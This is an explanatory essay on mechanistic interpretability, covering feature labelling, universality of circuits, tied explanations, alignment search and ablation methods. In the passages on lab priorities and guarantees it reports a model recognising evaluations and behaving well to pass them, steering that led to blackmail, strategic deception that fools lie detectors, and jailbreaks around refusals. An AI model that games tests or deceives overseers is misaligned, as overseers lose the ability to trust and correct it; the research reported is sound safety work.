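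## The case for nameable concepts and familiar circuits

Two preferences among explanations depend on what people already know, whereas counting bits or connections does not. One favours explanations built from concepts that people have words for, and the other favours circuits that researchers have already found in other networks. Both often take effect before there are finished explanations to compare, the first when researchers label features and the second when they decide which algorithms to look for.

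### How a feature gets its label

Training an SAE produces a dictionary of directions, but no descriptions of them. To find out what an entry stands for, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. People traditionally did this by hand, but in 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* automated the process. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 and wrote a short description of the neuron. Using only this description, it then predicted the neuron's activation at each point in a text. The description's score depended on how closely the predictions matched the real activations.

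*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to SAEs. Their program runs a model on 10 million tokens and records where each feature is active. For each feature, it picks 40 snippets of 32 tokens, highlights the active tokens and prompts a language model to describe the pattern. One feature was active in snippets such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the language model described it as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Labeling a million features this way costs about $200.

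A second model then tests the label. In the detection test, it receives 100 snippets that activate the feature and 100 that don't, and classifies them using only the label. If it accepts 85 of the first group and 5 of the second, it has classified 180 of the 200 correctly, so the label scores 90%.

Different labels can easily tie on such scores. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that in practice a label is based on a set of examples, not on the direction itself. Two labels that cover the same examples therefore get the same score. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might indicate that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and both labels fit every full stop.

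A feature's label depends partly on the instructions and snippets given to the labelling model. Paulo and colleagues ask for a concise description and tell the model that it needn't mention uninformative examples. Snippets with the strongest activations gave specific labels that missed weaker cases, while snippets from the whole range sometimes gave labels too broad to mean much. Newer systems consider several candidate explanations for each feature. *SAGE* (2025) tests and revises a set of rival explanations, and the agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) generates, refines and ranks hypotheses. The candidates are still limited to what a language model can put into ordinary words.

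### Features without labels

OpenAI published descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and just over 1,000 of them, about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more. SAE features score much better than neurons, which is a large part of their appeal, but many are still left out. In one SAE with 131,000 features per layer, Paulo and colleagues found that an average of 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens, so the labelling model had no examples to look at. They left features that depend on long stretches of text for future work, and note that bad labels are easy to filter out. Leaving features out is sensible for a catalogue, but an omitted feature can still affect what the network does.

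Sometimes a feature seems to lack a good label because researchers have looked only at the inputs that activate it. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature with no simple pattern in its inputs, whose label scored 0.6 on detection, where guessing would score 0.5. When they activated the feature themselves, the model produced words related to reputation, so the feature could be named, but only by its effect on the output.

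When researchers build circuits from feature labels, gaps in the labels can leave gaps in the circuits. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a language model reads feature descriptions and sorts the features into groups, which become the nodes of a circuit diagram. On two-step questions about capitals, this method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. But a feature with a vague description is hard to group, even if it strongly affects the answer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* notes that researchers often don't check labels by intervening on the features, so the labels may also be wrong.

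### Why a network might share our concepts

People have words for distinctions they found worth making, and they use those words in the text that language models learn to predict. A model will predict better if it keeps track of whether a passage is about a wedding or a lawsuit, so training should give it features for both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the more general premise that networks generalise to the extent that they learn the structure in their training data, and that the data inherit this structure from the world. Human concepts and network features might then resemble each other because both summarise the same world. If so, a feature that people can name should have a higher prior probability than a rival they can't.

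Early work on image classifiers encouraged this view. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, report that thousands of hours of studying neurons led them to believe that the typical neuron is understandable. In the network InceptionV1, they found some neurons for curves at particular angles and others for dogs' heads. Another family of neurons, which confused them at first, turned out to respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, which helps find an object's edge against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues also define a "meaningful feature" as one that responds to an "articulable property of the input". By that definition, a feature that nobody could ever describe isn't meaningful, whatever it does in the network.

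However, the argument from shared data has a gap. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write C_H for the concepts that a person understands and C_M for those that the network uses. Because the network is trained on human text, we have reason to expect that much of C_H lies inside C_M. But the preference for nameable features depends on the reverse, that most of C_M lies inside C_H. This could be false even if the network used every human concept, because it could also use many others that people don't understand.

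Another argument for nameable concepts and familiar circuits is that explanations are meant to produce understanding, so one that nobody can follow fails. But as with simplicity, being easier to understand doesn't make an explanation more likely to be true. An account that leaves out an unnamed feature is easier to follow, but it is wrong if that feature drives the output.

### Machine concepts and new words

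Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, agree that people need words for what they find, but doubt that the right words already exist. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, and their best examples come from games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, and the general idea behind the move is still unknown. In chess, researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were new to human players, then taught them to four top grandmasters. Since people could learn these concepts, the lack of a name was a poor reason to ignore them.

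Existing words can also mislead. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked how positive or negative a text was. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept *sentiment*ₘ, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. A researcher who calls it sentiment has less reason to look for those differences.

Their own experiments only partly show that new words can name concepts people lack words for. The researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word controlled the length of answers and another made answers more varied, but both stood for human concepts that the researchers taught to the model. A third stood for the model's own standard of a good answer. Interpretability needs words like this one, which convey a model's concepts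 to people, although people already had a word for "good".

The philosophers Kästner and Crook are more optimistic in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. In reply to a similar worry, they argue that scientists form new concepts all the time, and they see little reason to think that networks contain anything people could never grasp. For example, Olah and colleagues named the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 "high-low frequency detectors". Both sides want explanations that people can put into words, but they differ over how readily a researcher should settle for an existing word.

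Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and argue that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts and expectations that the interpreter starts with. For example, a chess grandmaster can use an explanation in terms of forks and pins that a beginner can't. They still require an explanation to match the network's internal steps, so readability alone isn't enough. But if readability varies from person to person, it's hard to see how it could be evidence about the network, which is the same for every reader.

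Vocabulary affects whether a neuron seems to have one meaning or several. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Zhang and colleagues treat the set of inputs that activate a neuron as a concept. On their view, this neuron looks like a mixture only because people have no word for that set. Olah and colleagues have evidence against applying this view to every such neuron. Images they generated to activate this one showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property in common. Elsewhere in the network, one layer has a neuron just for cars, and the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Since the network detects cars separately before combining them with dogs, it probably doesn't have a single car-and-dog concept.

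### What would count against human concepts

An individual label can fail in fairly clear ways. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) proposes that a correctly labelled neuron should be active on all and only the inputs that refer to the concept, and that the concept should affect the output through that neuron. Researchers can also test a label against a specific rival. Kästner and Crook describe how the InceptionV1 researchers considered whether their curve detectors might instead detect a fixed set of curved objects. They tried artificial curves with different fills and colours, and the neurons still responded. If the neurons had not responded, that would have counted against the label.

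The general preference is harder to refute. It rests on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, whose weak form is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of systems like these. They don't argue that it is true, but they accept that a convincing case against it should make researchers reconsider the whole project. Such a case would have to show that networks depend heavily on "alien concepts", which no translation or teaching could make clear to a person. Researchers' failure to find a label for a feature wouldn't be enough, as the reputation feature shows.

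Hewitt and colleagues also make the testable prediction that the gap between human and machine concepts will widen as machines become more capable. OpenAI did find that its method worked worse on larger models. But OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain, and scores rose when a stronger model wrote the descriptions. Low scores may therefore reflect either strange concepts or the limits of the model describing them.

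### Known circuits as a first guess

The preference for familiar circuits rests on the universality hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues stated as follows: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." It was the last of three claims they called speculative, and they compared the three to the biologist Theodor Schwann's 1839 claims about cells, the third of which was badly wrong. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four families of image classifier, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects, but they called this evidence anecdotal.

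If universality holds, a known circuit is a sensible first guess, just as a doctor does best to suspect the more common of two diseases that explain a patient's symptoms equally well. Suppose careful studies of 20 similar networks found circuit A in 15 and circuit B in 5. If both circuits fit the next network equally well, the odds are about three to one for A. A preference for simple circuits usually lacks this kind of evidence.

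A base rate is only as reliable as the experiments behind the cases it counts, though. Suppose mechanisms A and B are equally common, and experiments settled 12 of 20 cases, six for each. The other eight were ties, and researchers reported A every time because they already knew it. The literature now contains 14 cases of A and 6 of B, and the next researcher takes this as evidence for A. Doctors can check some of their diagnoses against later tests or autopsies, but interpretability researchers have to rely on the original experiments.

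Kästner and Crook give a theoretical reason to expect circuits to recur, based on Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's contravariance principle. Roughly, the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it well, so systems that do it efficiently should work alike. They add that developers increasingly use similar architectures, which narrows the options further. But the principle gives little reason to expect convergence on easy tasks, which researchers have used for much of their detailed circuit work. On this view, it is unsurprising that Méloux and colleagues counted tens of thousands of explanations for one small XOR network.

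### Starting from a short list

Familiarity has the most influence when researchers start with a few candidate algorithms, look for a part of the network that fits each one, and keep the algorithm with the highest IIA. The candidates tend to come from textbooks, the researchers' own ideas about how to solve the task, and circuits found in other networks. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to list candidates, so researchers may never test an unfamiliar algorithm.

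In a joint review by several laboratories on the website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath argue that mechanisms in neural networks are often surprising, so researchers should first use methods that require as few assumptions as possible, and then test the hypotheses that result. They compare the first stage to the cataloguing of finches' beaks that preceded the theory of evolution.

But methods that start without a hypothesis are still biased towards some answers. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of addition in language models. Other researchers had presented evidence that models place numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, much like the angle method for clock arithmetic. But circuit tracing with transcoders, sparse models that stand in for a network's MLPs, found features that work like entries in a lookup table, each for certain combinations of inputs. Lindsey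 and colleagues suspect that transcoders break up the helix, because their training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry. Tracing also explains one prompt at a time, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Researchers looking for a known algorithm may therefore have seen something that tracing missed.

### What would count against universality

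Olah and colleagues say that to support their hypothesis, researchers would have to show that the same features form in many models, and then that the same pattern of weights connects them. Finding neurons in two networks that are active on the same images isn't enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would often be active together. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* attempts something similar for circuits that compare numbers in several families of language model. Olah and colleagues think the most impressive support would be a feature that researchers first discovered in artificial networks and then found in animal brains.

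Features in different networks that only look alike, or matching features that are wired together differently, would be evidence against universality. Olah and colleagues say that the study of circuits would survive without universality, but its priorities would change. They compare this to a world in which every species had cells with completely different parts. Biologists might then study only a few important species, and interpretability researchers would likewise have to study a handful of important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

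## The case for reporting every mechanism that fits, or choosing by use

Two groups of researchers object to breaking ties with a default preference. Those who take a statistical view treat the whole set of tied explanations as the result. Pragmatists think it doesn't matter which explanation is true, as long as researchers can use the one they choose to predict and control what the network does.

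### Reporting the whole set

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the source of the two-pathway network, develops the statistical view most fully. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. They ran a standard analysis without correcting for the number of brain locations tested, and found activity that seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. Interpretability needs similar corrections, according to the paper, but they wouldn't decide between mechanisms that fit equally well.

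The proposed remedy starts with researchers stating an interpretability task, which has three ingredients. The first is a set of questions about the network, such as what it would output if a certain activation were 0, with a probability distribution μ that gives each question its weight. The second is a class ℰ of admissible explanations, and the third is a measure of error D. The expected error of an explanation e is then

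$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[\,D(q(N),\, S_e(q))\,\big]$$

where q(N) is the network's real answer to question q and S_e(q) is the answer that e predicts. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in ℰ has the lowest expected error, apart from differences that the researchers agreed in advance to ignore. If several share the lowest error, researchers should report all of them. With limited data they can only estimate the errors, so in practice they would report a confidence set, which contains every explanation that the data haven't ruled out.

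Common tests are special cases of this formula. For faithfulness, ℰ contains the possible circuits, the question is what happens when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and D is the distance between the ablated model's output and the full model's output. IIA is 1 − L when the questions are equally weighted interchange interventions and D is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Researchers who use these tests have therefore chosen ℰ, the questions and D, even if they don't say so.

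Researchers choose the task based on what they want to know, but once it is fixed, which explanations do best is an objective matter. Explanations can still tie, and measuring uncertainty more carefully won't break the tie. For example, an automated search that always tries connections in the same order may return the same circuit for every fresh sample of prompts, so the result would look stable even if a dozen other circuits fit equally well.

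### A preference as a restriction or a prior

In this framework, a preference can take one of two forms. It can restrict ℰ, for example to circuits with fewer than 100 connections or to a short list of known algorithms. A restriction is the harsher option, because it gives everything outside ℰ a probability of zero, and no evidence can then bring an excluded mechanism back. The alternative is to keep the wider class and declare a prior π over it. After collecting results T, researchers would update by Bayes' rule:

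$$\pi(e \mid T) \propto P(T \mid e)\,\pi(e)$$

Suppose four circuits, P, Q, R and S, fit every result equally well. The table shows the posterior under two priors. The first gives each circuit the same probability, and the second halves a circuit's probability for each extra connection. The last column shows the second posterior after a new experiment whose result rules out P and fits Q, R and S equally well.

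| Circuit | Connections | Equal prior | Prior favouring small circuits | Same prior, P ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 25% | 47% | 0% |
| Q | 6 | 25% | 24% | 44% |
| R | 6 | 25% | 24% | 44% |
| S | 8 | 25% | 6% | 11% |

Before the new experiment, each posterior equals its prior. Suppose an attention head belongs to P and Q but not to R or S. The probability that the mechanism includes this head is 50% under the equal prior and 71% under the prior that favors small circuits, so readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from that preference. A researcher who published only P, the smallest, would simply have reported that the network uses the head. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests using the posterior to pick as the next experiment the one that should reduce uncertainty most.

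The paper accepts simplicity priors as legitimate, but its criticism that the biases in current use are rarely validated also applies to declared priors. Researchers could validate a declared prior by testing it on networks with planted mechanisms and checking whether circuits with a posterior of 47% are the true ones about 47% of the time.

Reporting the whole set is also difficult. Méloux and colleagues could list about 45,500 explanations of one XOR network only because the network was tiny, and few readers would want the list. For a larger network, researchers could report what all the known candidates have in common, but that part can shrink as they find more candidates, as it did for Chen and colleagues. Researchers can also still choose a task that favours the explanation they prefer, since the framework only requires them to disclose that choice.

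### Accepting an explanation without believing it

Both *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism as a precedent for the pragmatic view. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen argued that science aims for theories that are empirically adequate, meaning right about everything observable. On this view, a physicist can accept and use a theory of electrons without believing that electrons exist. Simplicity is then a reason to use a theory but not to believe it. An interpretability researcher could likewise use a circuit to predict and steer a network while remaining agnostic about whether it is the real mechanism.

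But van Fraassen requires an empirically adequate theory to fit all observable events, including those nobody has observed yet. Researchers can read and overwrite every activation in a network, so the nearest equivalent of an adequate explanation would have to match the network under every possible intervention. The circuit {A} in the two-pathway network fails that test, even though it predicts every ordinary output. Under constructive empiricism, researchers would therefore not have to settle permanent ties, which matter little anyway, but they would still have to settle temporary ones. The looser idea that an explanation need only be useful for some purpose is closer to John Dewey's pragmatism.

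Philosophers have also questioned whether there is a single right answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises the hope of "carving neural networks at their joints", or dividing them into their true parts. Biologists treat a neuron's firing as one step in a larger mechanism, but they also explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is the true one, and which is more useful depends on the researcher's goal. Williams and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

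This pluralism is convincing for levels of description, since an account of ion channels and an account of firing neurons can both be true. But it resolves fewer ties than one might hope, because tied claims contradict each other, as when one researcher claims that a network relies on a single pathway and another claims that it relies on two. Those claims can't both be right, even if the researchers want the answer for different purposes.

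### How far the laboratories have moved

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. They now choose problems relevant to the safety of future AI and measure their progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models. They think researchers should judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by how much it helps with such tasks.

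Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model often recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better, despite years of work on them.

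The team also uses SAEs to illustrate what goes wrong without proxy tasks. It spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, and later concluded that it had learned little from these measurements. It learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data. The prediction turned out to be mostly false. This test of usefulness also met the requirement of the statistical view, because it checked a benefit that researchers had expected from sparse features.

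A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main focus had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misalignment that they don't put into words. It also studies models at other levels of abstraction.

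The DeepMind and Anthropic teams now choose which questions to work on by usefulness, but many of those questions still need a true answer. Neither team has concluded that any useful explanation will do. The DeepMind team wants explanations to yield predictions that could fail, and one of its recommended proxy tasks is to find a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model, so there is a right answer. Anthropic's new priorities include finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. If a model tries to cover up a forbidden action, investigators want to know why, and they can't report two incompatible causes.

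### Why guarantees need more than usefulness

Realists about mechanisms hold that a network runs a particular algorithm, whether or not anyone can tell which. Their practical argument against pragmatism is that two explanations that are equally useful on every input tested so far can make different predictions on the next one.

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests. One explanation is that it detects harmful topics, and another is that it detects the phrasing such requests usually have. If every harmful prompt in the tests has typical phrasing, both explanations make the same predictions. Their predictions differ when someone writes a harmful request as a poem. Joshi and colleagues also use refusal as an example. If researchers can cause refusals by changing certain activations, they can conclude that the change works under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the*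 refusal mechanism or that the change will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

Testing can still provide a limited guarantee. If an explanation predicts correctly on all of n randomly chosen inputs, one can be 95% confident that its error rate on inputs of the same kind is below about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 inputs. But the bound doesn't apply to inputs of a different kind, which people who write jailbreaks look for.

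The same thing can happen with proxy tasks. In the Claude example, several directions completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but only some of them led to blackmail. The DeepMind team also warns of this, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

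However, researchers may be unable to find the true mechanism even when they need it. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin on the race to read AI minds, Nanda said he didn't see "a realistic world" in which researchers understand enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. Wiblin summarised the more modest hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill in the gaps.

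A realist who settles a tie with an untested preference is no better off than a pragmatist, and may be more confident. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that anyone who wants the true algorithm first needs evidence that singles it out, though it doesn't reject realism. Until researchers have that evidence, reporting every mechanism that fits gives some protection against choosing the wrong one, provided the true mechanism is among them. If both explanations of the refusals predict that the model will refuse a certain request, that prediction doesn't depend on which is right. If they disagree, as with the poem, researchers know what to test next.

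### Are there mechanisms to find?

Some sceptics reject the search for mechanisms altogether. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that neural networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that people can hold in mind might take less than a kilobyte. If so short an explanation were possible, the model could probably have been far smaller. A short explanation would also leave out the unusual cases, where many of the risks lie. Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend working from the top down, by finding and adjusting patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty.

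The argument from size is strong against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but most mechanism claims cover a single behaviour. The circuit that ACDC found for completing year ranges has 68 connections. At about 15 bits each, listing them takes roughly 130 bytes, though describing what each part does would take more. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a months-long study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, in which the components that researchers had identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

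Williams and colleagues reply that researchers can look for mechanisms without working at the lowest level. A pattern across thousands of neurons can be part of a mechanism just as a single neuron can, so the top-down approach also looks for mechanisms, but at a higher level. It can still leave several explanations that fit equally well, as the competing directions in Claude show.

Recent work on neurons challenges the sceptics' suspicion that networks contain nothing people could grasp. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, including the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% are when the architecture has ordinary improvements and the size and training data stay the same. In *Neurons as an Interpretable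 Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons in language models are also sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

A neuron can look confusing when researchers consider only what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama model that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they judged neurons by use and found that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

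If these results hold up, researchers could study a network's own neurons instead of choosing between learned dictionaries. That would remove one source of ties but not the others, because the 85 perfect circuits in the XOR network consisted of ordinary neurons, and so did the separate groups that Yavuz found could each change a model's answer.

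## Can further experiments break the tie?

If researchers could always find an experiment for which the competing mechanisms predict different results, they would not need to prefer simple or familiar ones. In the two-pathway example, forcing one node to 1 is such an experiment. In a trained network, researchers first have to decide which activations to overwrite, and they often use an optimiser to choose them. If the optimiser is too loosely constrained, it can make almost any mechanism pass the test.

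### Finding where to intervene

To run an interchange intervention, a researcher has to guess where the network stores one of the algorithm's intermediate values, then copy the activations there from one run (the source) into another (the base). Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

A bad guess about the place can hide a mechanism. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network with two hidden neurons that computes AND:

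$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ, \qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

The network answers "true" when o is above zero.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | o | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Suppose a researcher claims that the network stores the two inputs separately and then combines them, and guesses that h₁ holds the first input. With 0, 1 as the base and 1, 1 as the source, the swap should change the first input to 1 and the answer to "true". But copying h₁ = 0.60 into the base run gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays "false". The other 15 pairings of base and source match the prediction, so the IIA is 94%.

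The claim is correct even though the guess was wrong. Each neuron holds a mixture of the two inputs, and rotating the activations back by 20 degrees gives x₁ and x₂ exactly as coordinates. If the researcher swaps the first of these coordinates and then undoes the rotation, all 16 answers match.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns the rotation instead of guessing it. For a layer with d activations, it overwrites k rotated coordinates:

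$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(R\,h_{\text{source}})_{1..k},\ (R\,h_{\text{base}})_{k+1..d}\big]$$

The network continues from h′, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation R to make the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's weights don't change.

When a perfect score leaves two claims possible, a further experiment can sometimes decide between them. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. DAS reached 100% IIA for an algorithm with a variable for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". But the researchers could split this variable into two parts, one for each word, so the model had apparently stored the words rather than the relation between them. In a network that compared two pairs of objects, they found variables for whether the objects in a pair were the same,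 and they couldn't split those variables in this way.

### Any algorithm can fit any network

A rotation is a linear map, meaning that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map can be any reversible function. They proved that, under five assumptions, a map with perfect IIA exists between any algorithm for a task and any network:

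- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with neurons to spare.
- The network solves the task.

Most of the proof's assumptions hold at least approximately for language models. The proof works because the activations at each layer identify the input, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variable from them. After a swap, the map can also set the activations to values that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

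Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice, using Pythia, a family of public language models, and the Mary-and-John task. Their algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks the right one. With an eight-layer non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect throughout the training of a 410-million-parameter model, although the model only began to do the task at around step 3,000. IIA was 100% for models of every size that still had random weights. On the task with two pairs of objects, the most complex map reached over 80% on an untrained network.

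These random baselines show that a perfect score can be very weak evidence. If a map reaches 100% whether or not the network runs the algorithm, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the score shouldn't change our confidence that the network runs it.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the perfect map, though. For an algorithm that copies the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the non-linear ones were too small. The maps for the Mary-and-John task worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names absent from their training data, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the failure.

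### Linearity as a preference

The theorem does not apply when only linear maps are allowed. There seems to be good reason to trust these maps, because on the 410-million-parameter model they came close to perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in step with its accuracy.

But the restriction assumes that networks store their variables linearly. If a network stored one along a curve, a linear search could miss it and lead researchers to reject the true mechanism. In effect, the restriction gives every non-linear mechanism a prior of zero. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards the linear view, but admit they can't formally explain why the results should support it. Even linear maps may add something that the network lacks, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

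Researchers could also allow every map and report how complex a map each algorithm needs. In the Pythia experiment, simpler maps were enough once the model had trained for longer. But choosing the algorithm that needs the simplest map brings back the preference for simplicity. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same argument about probes (classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations) and never settled it.

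There is some direct evidence for linearity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. This evidence is limited because researchers have mostly searched with linear tools. Random baselines can also help, because a class of maps that scores perfectly on untrained networks is too flexible, but they can't show that linear maps are flexible enough.

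Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) have since found in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also mislead. They imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. They then imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

Suppose this neuron is at −2 for "the man" and +2 for "the woman", and the direction that controls the verb is at −1 for singular and +1 for plural. A researcher swaps activations along the diagonal between the two, with "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source. The inputs differ by 4 in gender but not in number. The swap splits that difference equally, adding 2 to each direction. The verb direction moves from −1 to +1 and the model writes "the man are", so gender appears to control the verb even though the model never uses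 it.

Real models contain directions that separate inputs by a property the model doesn't use for the task, although they don't contain neurons this useless. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such spurious features with DAS in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching the algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be real.

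### Dormant pathways

A similar problem had already started a dispute over whether some interventions count as evidence. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues describe a network with one input x and three hidden neurons. The first and third neurons copy x, and the second is always 0. The output is the third neuron plus twice the second, so it equals x. The first neuron does not affect the output, and the second would if it were ever active.

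If the base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 5, the base activations are (1, 0, 1) and the source activations are (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the diagonal between the first two neurons adds 2 to each, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third neuron also gives 5. The test therefore can't distinguish the neuron that produces the output from a pair in which one neuron is disconnected and the other is dormant.

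Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task. Swapping activations along one direction in an MLP cut the right name's lead by 46.7%, whereas swapping all of the MLP's activations slightly increased it. Comparing the effect of a part with that of the whole doesn't separate real features from illusions, even though a larger effect from the part seems suspicious. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine also had more effect than swapping everything at its location.

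As a better check, they propose removing the disconnected part of the direction and swapping only the rest. In the small network, that leaves the second neuron, which is 0 for both inputs. The swap therefore has no effect, which reveals the illusion.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an intervention isn't faulty just because it makes use of directions that normally have no effect on the output. As Sutter and colleagues summarise the reply, the illusions may be artefacts of how one evaluates the intervention, and whether they are illusions at all depends on one's definition of causality. (Atticus Geiger, who co-developed DAS, is an author of both papers.)

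Running more swaps won't settle the disagreement, because both sides can agree on what happens in each one. They seem to be answering different questions. One is what the network would do in a given state. For that question, the dormant neuron's effect is real, and it could matter if some unusual input activated the neuron. The other question is how the network produces its ordinary answers, and a neuron that is always 0 plays no part in that.

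### How the test affects a circuit's score

Circuits pose a similar problem because their scores depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, identified six ways such experiments vary and retested three published circuits. The Mary-and-John circuit and one for completing code documentation were much less faithful than their discoverers had reported. The researchers add that a set of prompts doesn't by itself define a correct circuit.

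The choice of ablation also affects which circuits a search finds. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on GPT-2 several times with the same threshold, changing only the arbitrary order in which it tried the attention heads within each layer. When they replaced activations with values from other inputs, the circuits averaged 353 connections. Of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, 174 (29%) appeared in all of them. When they used zeros instead, the circuits averaged 2,195 connections, and only 302 of 6,951 (4%) appeared in all of them. Yet both sets of circuits got roughly 90% of answers right.

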